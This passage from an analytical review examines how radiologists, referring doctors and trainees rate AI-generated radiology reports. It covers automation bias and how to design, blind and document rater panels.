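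The radiologists judged the human impressions more coherent, more comprehensive, more consistent with the findings and less harmful than GPT-4's. The referring doctors, by contrast, found GPT-4's impressions more coherent and less harmful. The two groups also disagreed about omissions. Missing information was among the main reasons for GPT-4's lower scores, yet Sun and colleagues report that some referring doctors favoured its impressions partly because they seemed less likely to omit important information.

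GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores don't show what current models can do. Two referring doctors are also too few to represent their profession, and Sun and colleagues don't mention hiding the source of each impression from the raters. The study still helps interpret the cancer-centre results because its GPT-4 prompt asked for a single short line. The referring doctors were therefore probably not just rewarding length, and a general preference for long text can't explain the results of both studies.

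Radiologists and referring doctors sometimes agree. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated dental CT reports written by a model, by radiologists at three levels of experience, and by those radiologists editing the model's drafts. Expert radiologists (the paper doesn't give their number) ranked and scored the reports, as did four clinicians from different dental departments, including oral surgery and orthodontics.

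Radiologists and clinicians scored the reports in a similar pattern, although the clinicians' scores were closer together. For one patient with a jaw cyst, a radiologist and a clinician each ranked seven reports, and their rankings of any given report differed by at most one place. Both gave last place to a trainee's report that suggested a tumour.

Radiologists and clinicians differed most clearly on structure. When trainee radiologists edited the model's draft instead of writing their own report, the coherence scores given by radiologists improved by 1.05 points on a four-point scale, while those given by clinicians improved by only 0.34. The clinicians apparently cared less about tidy presentation. Scores for clinical usefulness improved by almost the same amount in both professions (0.45 and 0.43).

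The studies may have reached different results because the dental reports varied more in substance. The radiologists counted more omissions in the trainees' reports than in the model's, and judged 69% of the trainees' omissions clinically significant, compared with 19% of the model's. A surgeon and a radiologist can both see that a report is worse if it omits a cyst. The three versions in the cancer-centre study were about equally correct, so raters' preferences would have depended on length and emphasis. If this is right, a rater's profession will matter more as models improve and serious errors become rarer.

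### Eighteen radiologists and one kind of summary

Radiologists can disagree in the same way among themselves. In the Moscow study by Borisov and colleagues, the 18 radiologists had 1 to 17 years' experience. They were the intended readers of the health-record summaries, yet they disagreed about what a summary should contain while the researchers were defining the task.

Radiologists who mainly see cancer patients expected to be told the types of treatment, the number of treatment cycles and the results of blood tests that track tumours. These details were superfluous for a radiologist who reads preventive screening scans. Radiologists in emergency and children's medicine had different requirements. Borisov and colleagues also mention each hospital's traditions and the type of scan as factors, since CT and MRI may call for more background than a plain X-ray. Radiologists differed on whether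 they wanted a list of the patient's medicines.

A scoring form can't remove this disagreement. The Moscow form gave a 5 for completeness to a summary that included all important details, and a 5 for redundancy to one that included only the necessary ones. A cancer radiologist could mark a summary down for completeness if it left out the patient's six cycles of chemotherapy, while a screening radiologist could mark it down for redundancy if it mentioned them. Both would be applying the scales correctly, because which details are "important" or "necessary" depends on the reader's job.

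Borisov and colleagues describe these differences but didn't measure them. Three radiologists discussed each summary and agreed on a single score, so the published averages can't show whether cancer radiologists scored differently from the others. Each score may reflect a real compromise or just the view of the most senior or most insistent radiologist. The researchers recommend including a cognitive scientist to help such a large group communicate and avoid excessive disputes.

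### The same physicians with two different answers

The same doctor can prefer different versions of a report depending on the question asked. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4 shorten ten Italian breast reports to 50 words each. Ten breast radiologists and ten physicians from other fields, including oncology, pathology and family medicine, compared every simplified version with the original.

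| Question | Radiologist's report | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer? | 148 (74%) | 52 (26%) |
| Which is better for the patient? | 38 (19%) | 162 (81%) |

Each row covers the same 200 evaluations, so the answers must overlap. In at least 110 of the 200 (148 + 162 − 200), a physician preferred the radiologist's report personally but thought the AI version better for the patient. These answers are consistent, because a physician needs the exact category and measurements, while a patient may mainly want to know whether anything is wrong. But with the same physicians and texts, a study that asked only about personal preference would have favored the radiologist's reports, and one that asked only about patients would have favored the AI versions.

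Patients favored the AI version less consistently than the physicians expected. In a separate survey, 314 patients preferred it in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations. The comparison is rough because patients chose the version they preferred, while physicians chose the one they thought suited patients better, and only the physicians knew which version came from ChatGPT. Still, patients chose the original report more than a third of the time, so a physician's opinion is an imperfect substitute for asking patients.

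Magni and colleagues don't report separate results for the breast radiologists and the other physicians, so the study shows the effect of the question but not whether the two groups answered it differently.

### Subspecialists and general radiologists

No published study appears to have had subspecialists and general radiologists rate the same generated reports. There is reason to expect their ratings to differ, since a breast radiologist might insist on the exact BI-RADS term where a general radiologist would accept a plain description, and might also spot a wrong category sooner. The existing studies can't confirm this because all seven radiologists in the cancer-centre study specialised in abdominal imaging, and the breast-report study by Verdone and colleagues compared breast subspecialists only with residents.

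The two closest studies asked radiologists to make diagnoses instead of rating reports. In *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT's diagnostic performance with radiologists* (Mitsuyama, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2024), two neuroradiologists and three "general radiologists" read the written findings of 150 brain tumour scans and each suggested three diagnoses for each scan. The neuroradiologists included the correct diagnosis in 87% and 89% of cases, and the general radiologists in 73% to 83%. When only the diagnosis they considered most likely was counted, the neuroradiologists were correct in 65% and 79% of cases and the general radiologists in 65% to 73%, so the two groups overlapped.

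Mitsuyama and colleagues also report slightly higher agreement within each group than between them, but the pattern is weak. Kappa was 0.46 between the two neuroradiologists, 0.36 to 0.43 between a neuroradiologist and a general radiologist, and only 0.38 for one pair of general radiologists. The general radiologists were residents with 2 to 4 years' experience, while the neuroradiologists had 8 and 13 years, so any difference could come from seniority as easily as from specialty.

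In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice, while a list of five possible diagnoses made no significant difference. General radiologists and subspecialists both did better with the reasoning than with the list.

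This suggests that the two groups respond to a model's text in broadly similar ways, but it can't show whether one group is better at judging it. Spitzer and colleagues scored the general radiologists on all 20 cases and the subspecialists only on cases in their own field. Participants could also tick more than one field, so one person could count in both groups.

### Mistakes, needs and averages

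*Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* relied on three clinical experts and notes as a limitation that an oncologist, a radiologist and a lung specialist may have different preferences. Whether such differences are a fault in the evaluation depends on what the raters disagree about.

Some disagreements are about facts. If an impression mentions a pneumonia that the findings don't support, a referring doctor who gives it full marks for accuracy has made a mistake, even if the sentence seemed helpful. Other disagreements are about priorities, such as whether six points are too many. That depends on what the reader has to do next, so looking at the scan again won't settle it.

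Judging harm requires the knowledge of both radiologists and referring doctors. A radiologist is better able to notice that a statement goes beyond the findings, while the referring doctor knows whether it would change the treatment. In the study by Sun and colleagues, radiologists considered GPT-4's impressions more harmful and referring doctors considered them less harmful, so at least one group was probably wrong about what would happen to patients. Adding more raters wouldn't show which group was wrong. A better test would give some doctors GPT-4's impression and others the impression it was compared with, then check whether their decisions differ.

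That test would also guard against mistaking preferences for needs. The oncologists may have liked the long impressions and still overlooked an important point in the middle of one, since doctors can be better at judging what they want to read than what they will miss. About 7% of the doctors surveyed by Kassab and colleagues admitted to a medical error caused by reading a report too carelessly, and another 39% weren't sure whether they had made one.

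Averaging across professions hides these differences. Raters preferred the generic model in 18% of all 680 choices in the cancer-centre study, but the three groups' own shares were 4%, 14% and 34%. The average also depends on the mix of raters. If each rater judged the same number of cases and preferences stayed the same, a panel of nine independent radiologists and one oncologist would choose the generic model about 16% of the time, while one independent radiologist and nine oncologists would choose it about 32% of the time for the same impressions.

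Averaging can also hide a disagreement between the two groups. If radiologists score a model's impressions one point below the human-written ones and an equal number of referring doctors score them one point above, the combined average shows no difference. A developer could then describe the model as equivalent to a radiologist, although neither group rated it that way.

Reporting results separately for each profession avoids this, but it doesn't show which report a hospital should issue. Phadke and colleagues favour models that adapt to the user, which works well for drafts because each radiologist can have a preferred style. The finished report is harder to adapt because an emergency doctor, an oncologist and the patient may all read the same text. A hospital could add a separate summary for some readers, but someone would have to check that it agrees with the report. If the hospital issues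 only one version, it has to decide which readers' needs come first.

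## Finding errors with the images, with a reference report or from the text alone

A rater's job affects which faults matter to them, but the faults they can find depend on what they can check the generated report against. Some evaluations give raters only the generated text, while others add a reference report or the scan.

Suppose the model adds the impression "Left lower lobe pneumonia" to the invented pneumonia report. The findings put the pneumonia on the right, so a rater with only the text can tell that one of the sides is wrong, but not which. The rater also can't tell from the text that an effusion is missing. With a reference report that mentions a right-sided pneumonia and a small effusion, the rater could identify both errors. But if its author thought the effusion too small to mention, the rater would still miss the omission. A rater with the X-ray can find the effusion even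 if neither report mentions it, but only if they can recognise one.

### Twelve radiologists and 64 planted errors

Even errors that are visible in the text are easy to miss. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 50 Chinese emergency reports and mixed those reports with 50 clean ones. The errors were of kinds that occur in practice, such as a liver lesion measuring 1.2 cm in the findings but 1.2 mm in the impression. Twelve radiologists looked for the errors in two groups of six, each with two people from every level. The second group's conditions were meant to match those of a model that had first received six sample reports.

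| Share of the 64 errors found | First group | Second group | All four readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 73%, 72% | 94%, 84% | 81% |
| Attending radiologists | 69%, 66% | 70%, 69% | 68% |
| Residents | 41%, 36% | 53%, 52% | 45% |

In both groups, each senior radiologist found more errors than each attending, and each attending found more than each resident. Each group had two people at each of the three levels, which allows 90 possible orders of level, so if training made no difference, this order would appear in both groups about once in 8,100 tries. That is unusually clear evidence for a study with four people at each level. The second group did better at every level, possibly because of the samples or because the groups consisted of different people.

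Adding up the published counts for each type of error gives a partial test of the idea that beginners mainly notice language:

| Error type | Seniors | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Omitted words or findings | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Wrong side | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Wrong or extra words | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Other, such as wrong units or dates | 77% | 65% | 23% |

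(One attending's counts by type add up to three fewer than that attending's total, so the middle column may be slightly low.)

Residents came closest to the seniors on spelling, as the idea predicts. But they were furthest behind on the "other" errors, which include wrong dates, and noticing a wrong date takes no more medical knowledge than noticing a misspelling. Some of the seniors' advantage may come from practice at checking other people's reports.

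Pairwise kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.66 and was lowest between the two attendings in the first group, who had found almost the same number of errors. If Shen and colleagues calculated kappa error by error, these two must have caught largely different errors, and together they would have found about 89% of them, compared with 69% for the better of the two alone. For finding errors, it can therefore make sense to combine everything the raters mark instead of keeping only what most of them agree on. The combined list also includes all their false alarms, but here each radiologist raised them in only 2% to 8% of reports.

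The fastest radiologist averaged 109 seconds per report and the slowest 193, or about three to five and a half hours for all 100 reports. Shen and colleagues don't break these times down by seniority, so it isn't clear whether the senior radiologists found more errors because they read for longer.

Planted errors may not represent real ones. Half the reports in the test contained at least one, so raters probably searched harder than they would in routine work. In a further test on reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals, an attending found 71.7% of the errors and a resident found 61.7%. This gap is smaller than in the main test, but the further test had only one rater at each level.

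A second study of text-only checking, *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026), had similar results. Radiologists with three to ten years' experience found and correctly classified 45% to 67% of errors, taking about a minute per report.

Both studies tested the proofreading of ordinary hospital reports, in which many errors are typing or dictation mistakes. A language model rarely misspells a word and is more likely to write a coherent report that misreads the scan. Yesil points out that a text-only check would miss such an error, a limitation that also applies to the Milan study.

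The text can be enough for raters to find a model's errors when the model also worked only from text, as when it writes an impression from a radiologist's dictated findings. Any mistake in the findings will remain, but the model didn't make it.

### What a reference report brings with it

A reference report records what another radiologist saw in the scan, so the rater needs less skill at reading images and can compare the two short texts fairly quickly. But the reference can be wrong. In the Flamingo-CXR study, raters found an average of 0.15 errors per radiologist-written report on the abnormal Indian scans. If the reference contains an error, a correct generated report can lose marks for disagreeing with it.

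Even an accurate reference report reflects its author's reporting habits. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, measured how much these habits affect automatic scores. They had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite radiologists' chest X-ray reports in up to 12 ways without changing the medical content. One rewrite turned prose into a template, another left out most of the normal findings, and another replaced terms with near-synonyms, such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette" for "cardiomegaly".

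Thirteen board-certified radiologists checked 480 pairs, each with an original report and one rewrite, and judged whether a doctor treating the patient would make the same decisions from either version.

| Judgement | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 429 | 89.4% |
| Minor discrepancy, with no effect on care | 45 | 9.4% |
| Major discrepancy, which could change care | 6 | 1.2% |

Two radiologists first judged each pair and agreed on 68.5% of them. A third settled most of the rest, and a fourth decided the 11 pairs on which the first three all differed. Many of these disagreements may have been about which label to apply, because a "minor discrepancy" meant a difference in style or detail that wouldn't affect care, and nearly every rewrite introduced one on purpose. Still, if radiologists often disagree about whether two versions of the same report match, they will probably disagree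 at least as often when a model wrote one of the reports from its own reading of the scan.

Jeong and colleagues then scored the output of nine report-writing models against both the original references and the rewrites. In one case, a model missed a granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, but correctly reported no abnormality of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. On GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to match the findings in two reports, the model's report scored 0.833 against the original reference but 0 against a rewrite that condensed the normal findings, even though radiologists had confirmed that the two references were equivalent.

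To compare the metrics, Jeong and colleagues calculated how much each rewriting style changed the average score for 36 combinations of model and dataset. They then divided each change by the metric's standard deviation across the 36 combinations. The table shows the spread of the middle half of the changes. A spread of zero would mean that the scores of those combinations all changed by the same amount.

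| Metric | Average spread across styles | Spread for the most disruptive style |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| RaTEScore | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |

CRIMSON, the steadiest of the five, also uses a language model and ignores normal findings by design. The last three rely more on matching specific terms, so they tend to give higher scores to models that share the reference's vocabulary. On one dataset, the model MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports, while MedGemma-4B used it in 0.7%. When the rewritten references used that word for the heart and mediastinum (the space between the lungs) together, MedVersa's average score rose by 0.07 and MedGemma-4B's fell by 0.13.

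Such shifts can reverse a ranking. The model Libra scored significantly better than the model CheXOne on RadCliQ-v1 when their reports were compared with the original reports in the MIMIC-CXR dataset. When they were compared with the 12 sets of rewrites, Libra was significantly better on only two sets, CheXOne was better on six, and the models tied on the other four.

These results are for software, and a human rater should do better. A radiologist knows that "no acute abnormality" rules out a large effusion, and probably wouldn't lower a report's score from nearly full marks to zero because the reference was shorter. But a rater told to count everything in the reference that the candidate report lacks will still count more omissions when the reference is long than when it is short.

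Jeong and colleagues recommend that a hospital considering a model use references in its own style, since following local conventions may be part of a report's quality. For general comparisons between models, they suggest scoring against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary. Raters also can't use a brief reference to check details it leaves out. If the generated report gives the size of a nodule and the reference mentions only "a nodule", the rater needs the scan to check the size.

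### What a rater needs to read the scan

A rater who has the images can check the report against the patient's anatomy instead of another doctor's account of it. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), a junior and a senior radiologist judged 100 reports on liver MRI scans using only the images. A model had written 40 of the reports, but the radiologists didn't know which. The junior radiologist accepted 75% of the generated reports and 95% of the originals, and the senior accepted 70% and 100%.

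The paper gives their kappa as 0.97, which is impossible given their acceptance rates. The numbers of reports they accepted differ by two for the generated reports and three for the originals, so the radiologists must have disagreed on at least five of the 100. Kappa for accepting or rejecting a report could therefore be no higher than about 0.77. Their overall verdicts on the model were still close.

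Evaluations without a reference report depend more on the rater's own judgement. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven thoracic radiologists worked without a reference and found most of the generated chest reports acceptable. Specialists are a reasonable choice for this task because a less skilled rater may get little help from the scan.

In a study published in *Radiology* in May 2026, Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich measured how much reading skill varies between doctors. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they recruited four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal radiology training. All twelve read the same 40 brain MRI scans, which were difficult enough for a subspecialty examination. For each scan, they described the main finding and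 listed up to three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on the reader's description, and the reader could revise their list.

| Readers (four in each group) | Correct diagnosis listed, alone | With GPT-4.1 | Gain in percentage points | Gain as a share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 19.4 | 34% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 14.7 | 36% |
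| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 | 26% |

The first column of results matters most for rating, because a doctor who can't include the right diagnosis in a list of three often can't tell that a report has the wrong one. *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, a summary of the study, notes that the neuroradiologists' written descriptions received the highest ratings for correctness and completeness. The radiology residents' descriptions were also highly correct but less complete. As raters, these residents might catch a false statement in a report but miss the omission of a finding they hadn't seen themselves.

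More experienced readers gained less from GPT-4.1. *The Expertise Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a statistically significant negative association between a reader's experience and the benefit from the model. Much of this difference arises because the neuroradiologists could improve by at most 16.9 points. As a share of the possible improvement, the three groups' gains are much closer together. The neuroradiologists also had little to gain because GPT-4.1 and the two other models tested, working from the neuroradiologists' descriptions, were right in 78.8% to 83.8% of cases, about as often as the neuroradiologists were on their own.

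The gains combine the cases where a reader accepted a correct suggestion with the smaller number where a reader gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, so they don't show that experienced doctors are better at resisting a model's mistakes. Some readers also rejected correct suggestions. A rater who did that would mark a true statement in a generated report as an error, which would wrongly count against the model.

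Reading the images adds more time for some examinations than for others. Experienced residents in the gaze study looked at each chest X-ray for only about eight seconds, but a CT or MRI scan can contain hundreds of images, so a full check means reading the examination again. Even then, a rater who has only the current images can't check whether a nodule has grown.

### When a wrong report is convincing

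Even with the images on screen, a rater who has read the report first does not judge the scan independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

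| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers could see every mammogram, yet even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so an evaluation containing only good reports wouldn't have revealed the difference between them. The problem is probably smaller when people rate reports, because in this experiment the researchers deliberately built up the readers' trust and asked them to classify the mammogram, not to look for faults in the suggestion. Each suggestion was also just a category, whereas a full report includes reasons, which could either expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

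Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied the effect of such reasons in a paper published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. RT Medical's company blog post, *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, gives more detail on the design. The readers first worked alone, choosing from a list of possible diagnoses. In a second session, they saw a suggestion and a rationale from one of two randomly assigned models. GPT-5, working from radiologists' descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o, working from the images, was right 27% of the time.

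AuntMinnie reports the results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that an outcome was more likely and a value below 1 that it was less likely:

| | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Better rationale: rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale: accepting an incorrect suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise: accepting an incorrect suggestion | 0.54 |
| Greater reader confidence: accepting an incorrect suggestion | 0.80 |

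Better rationales thus made readers more likely to accept both correct and incorrect suggestions. Suppose a less expert reader accepts half of the incorrect suggestions. An odds ratio of 0.54 means that a more expert reader would still accept about 35% of them, while an odds ratio of 1.71 means that a better rationale would raise the less expert reader's acceptance to about 63%.

In one case, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with a rationale rated 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. The rationale may not be the only reason they did. A model can probably produce a good rationale for a wrong diagnosis most often when the scan resembles that diagnosis, and such scans would mislead readers anyway. Since Song and colleagues didn't assign good and bad rationales at random, their odds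 ratios can't fully separate the effect of persuasive writing from that of difficult cases.

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 radiologists different forms of advice from GPT-4, and their results suggest that detailed reasoning doesn't always make errors more persuasive. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a short answer. With a list of five possible diagnoses, they matched its first choice 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning, and in seven when it gave a list, so the comparison depends heavily on which cases those were. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without advice.

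Other studies support the link between expertise and resistance to error, though less directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which 20 residents at two levels of training read invented breast imaging cases as text. Residents at the higher level had far lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though according to the paper this needs confirming in a bigger group. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which people without medical training trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Primary care clinicians were not misled in this way.

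These results don't measure how many errors a rater would miss in a generated report. Song's and Schramm's readers had to decide on a diagnosis, while a rater checks many separate statements and can reject one without replacing it. Raters also know they are meant to look for faults, which should make them more sceptical. But they usually see the report before forming their own opinion, whereas the readers in both studies gave their own diagnoses first.

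An evaluation could ask raters to write down their own findings before they open the report. RT Medical recommends a similar order for everyday use because readers who were confident in their own view accepted fewer errors. Writing findings first would slow each rating and is only a partial safeguard. Song's readers had already worked through the cases alone, and four out of five still accepted the sarcoma.

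## Choosing raters and documenting who they were

Writing down findings before opening the report helps only raters who can read the scan well. But many questions about a report don't require that skill, and some require knowledge that radiologists lack. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 human evaluations and recommends raters who represent the model's actual users. That works for usefulness and clarity but not for accuracy, because a patient can read a simplified report without being able to tell whether it is true. It is safer for researchers to decide what claim they want to make and then choose raters who can judge it.

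### From the claim to the rater

| Claim | Suitable rater | What the rater needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| The report describes the scan correctly | A radiologist trained in that area | The scan, earlier scans and the patient's history |
| The impression follows from the findings | An attending radiologist | The findings and the impression |
| The report helps the referring doctor decide what to do | Doctors who order that kind of scan | The report and the patient's clinical details |
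| An error could change the patient's care | A radiologist and a referring doctor | The report, the correction and the clinical details |
| Patients can understand the simplified report | Patients, including some who find medical text difficult | The simplified report as they would receive it |
| The simplified report is still accurate | A radiologist | Both versions |
| The report follows the required format | Trained non-specialists | The report and a written checklist |

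Format checks include whether every heading is present and every measurement has a unit. Trained non-specialists already do harder work than this. The review *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* found 33 studies that compared a model's output with human labels. Clinicians supplied the labels in 22 of these studies, and trained non-experts, such as medical students and researchers, supplied them in 10.

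Evaluations often use one group of raters for every claim. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found clinicians judging qualities that depend on the reader, such as comprehensibility and empathy. Of the 45 studies on health information for patients and the public, 20 assessed whether the text was understandable, and the review's study lists show that 14 of those used only clinicians as raters. Scores from these all-clinician panels show only that clinicians expected readers to find the text clear. Physicians can be wrong about how patients will respond to a text, as when they overestimated how often patients would prefer simplified breast reports.

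If suitable raters aren't available, researchers can narrow the claim to what the available raters can judge. For example, if three residents compare generated impressions with the findings and find few contradictions, researchers can report that result. Claiming that the model is safe for clinical use would also require someone to check the findings against the scan and someone to judge the consequences of the errors.

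### A tiered panel for 400 reports

The raters best suited to judging accuracy are usually the scarcest. A tiered panel saves their time by having trainees screen every report and flag any that may contain a clinically significant error. Attending radiologists then review the flagged reports and a random sample of the rest. A subspecialist reads only the reports on which the trainee and the attending disagree.

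Suppose trainees screen 400 generated reports and flag 80. The attendings review those 80 and another 80 chosen at random from the 320 that the trainees passed. They disagree with the trainees on about 40 reports, which go to the subspecialist. The final counts are:

| Trainee's decision | Reports | Reviewed by attendings | Clinically significant error found | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
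| Flagged | 80 | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| Passed | 320 | 80 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 400 | 160 | 54 | 72 |

The attendings reviewed a quarter of the 320 passed reports and found six errors, which scales to about 24 among all 320. Adding the 48 errors the trainees caught gives an estimated error rate of 72 out of 400, or 18%. By that estimate, the trainees caught about two-thirds of the errors.

Without the random sample, the researchers would know of only 48 faulty reports and would put the error rate at 12%. They also could not tell how many errors the trainees missed, because they would know only about the errors trainees had flagged. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this verification bias.

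The problem is worse when the evaluation compares two models. Trainees may be more likely to miss an omission in a fluent report than in a clumsy one, so the more fluent model would appear safer. To detect this, the attendings need to review a separate random sample of the reports that trainees passed from each model.

The estimate of 24 missed errors is imprecise. The attendings found six in a sample of 80, so the true number among the 320 could plausibly be from about 11 to 46. The trainees may therefore have caught as few as half of the errors or as many as four-fifths. Even if the attendings had found no errors in the sample, the trainees could have missed about ten. A larger sample would narrow the range but take more of the attendings' time. At five minutes per report, reviewing 160 reports instead of 400 saves 20 hours.

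The calculation also treats the attendings' verdicts as correct, although attendings found only 68% of the planted errors in the emergency reports that Shen and colleagues tested. The real error rate is therefore probably above 18%. Attendings may search harder if they know a trainee has flagged a report, so they should receive the flagged and passed reports shuffled together and unlabeled.

A tiered panel is better for resolving disagreements about errors of fact than about preferences. If an attending and a trainee disagree about whether a report is too long, the subspecialist can only add a third opinion.

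### Sharing or dividing the reports

A panel can share the reports, so that everyone rates all of them, or divide them, so that each person rates a different set. Suppose four radiologists have time to rate 100 reports each. The last column of the table uses the 3/n rule and assumes that the raters miss nothing:

| Design | Different reports | Ratings per report | If all reports are clean, harmful errors could still affect up to |
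|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates the same 100 | 100 | 4 | 3% |
| 40 shared, plus 60 of each rater's own | 280 | 4 or 1 | 1.1% |
| Each rater has a different 100 | 400 | 1 | 0.75% |

Dividing the reports is better for finding rare errors, because the panel sees four times as many. But with no report in common, the researchers can't measure agreement or tell whether low scores come from a strict radiologist or a poor batch of reports. The mixed design keeps most of the variety and still provides 40 shared reports for measuring agreement and how strictly each radiologist scores. Those 40 should be chosen at random, since agreement on unusually easy or difficult reports would not represent the rest.

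When an evaluation compares models, dividing the work among radiologists by patient is safest. Each radiologist then rates every model's report for their assigned patients, so a strict rater doesn't put any one model at a disadvantage.

Extra reports do surprisingly little to make a model's average score more certain. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 points for report quality, 0.3 for rater severity and 0.7 for everything else. With R different reports, k raters and 400 ratings in total, the standard error of the average is:

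√(0.6²/R + 0.3²/k + 0.7²/400)

The standard error is 0.165 if the four radiologists all rate the same 100 reports and 0.157 if each rates a different 100. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only four raters, whose average severity may differ from that of radiologists in general. Eight radiologists who each rated 50 different reports would reduce the standard error to 0.116 with the same total number of ratings. Where recruitment allows, it is better to have more people rate fewer reports each.

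### Comparing levels of expertise

A study that compares residents with attendings needs both groups to rate the same reports. Otherwise, the residents may give higher scores because they received better reports. If there are too many reports for everyone to rate, the researchers can split them into batches and give each batch to at least two residents and two attendings.

The study also needs several raters at each level. With only one resident and one attending, rating more reports wouldn't show whether a difference between them came from their training or was personal, like the one between the two residents in Milan.

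The average scores given by the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers suggest that raters' severity varies with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 points. If radiologists vary as much, differences in severity alone give the difference between two expertise levels a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/k), where k is the number of raters at each level. That is 0.42 points with one rater at each level, 0.21 with four and 0.11 with sixteen. Even with an unlimited number of reports, a study would need about 16 raters at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. None of the direct comparisons of residents and attendings described earlier had close to that many raters.

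### Blinding and independence

Garcia and colleagues list blinding and randomisation among the safeguards against raters' biases. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 80 didn't report whether raters were blinded to the source of the text, 41 reported that they were, and 20 reported that they weren't.

Raters can recognise a model by the length or layout of its reports even when its name is removed, as they probably did with the generic impressions in the cancer-centre study. Researchers can give all the reports the same formatting and, after the last rating, ask raters to guess where each report came from. If the guesses are much better than chance, the raters' opinions of AI may have affected the scores. Raters should not see one another's scores until they have submitted their own.

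Some raters have a stake in the result. Radiologists who rate their own impressions, as four did in the cancer-centre study, may favour them. The model's developers have an even clearer interest in its success, and their knowledge of its usual mistakes could make them either better or more forgiving judges. They can explain the task to the raters but shouldn't score the reports themselves.

A study from another field shows how to recruit raters who are more independent. In *Inter-rater reliability of the extended Composite Quality Score (CQS-2)*, which tested a method of appraising clinical trials, four investigators each recruited one rater. The raters could have no known academic collaboration, such as a joint publication listed in PubMed, with the investigators or with one another. The principal investigator knew all four names, but the other investigators learned of one another's choices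 only after the rating was complete.

Pay can also influence the ratings. A fee per report rewards speed, which makes raters more likely to miss omissions. An hourly rate avoids this incentive. Unpaid raters are often colleagues or trainees of the researchers, and a resident may hesitate to criticise a model built by the professor who supervises them. Payment from the developer is a possible conflict of interest even at an ordinary rate, so a paper should report the rate and who paid it.

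In studies of tools for clinicians, Tam and colleagues found that most raters came from a single institution. Such raters may agree well because they learned the same reporting habits, and adding more colleagues from their department won't reveal a preference they all share. Two radiologists from each of three hospitals would tell the developer more than six from one, especially if the developer hopes to sell the model elsewhere.

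### What to report about each rater

The number of relevant scans a rater reads per year is more useful than years since training, which papers give most readily but which can mislead. A neuroradiologist with 15 years' experience may not have read a chest X-ray for ten of them. The language raters normally report in matters when they judge wording in another. Their familiarity with LLMs also matters, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognise its style and know where it tends to go wrong.

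Reporting each rater's scores under a code such as "Radiologist 1" lets readers see whether one strict rater produced the result. If a rater's exact specialty and years of experience could identify them, as in a small department, a range such as "10 to 15 years" is enough.

The main guidelines cover these details unevenly:

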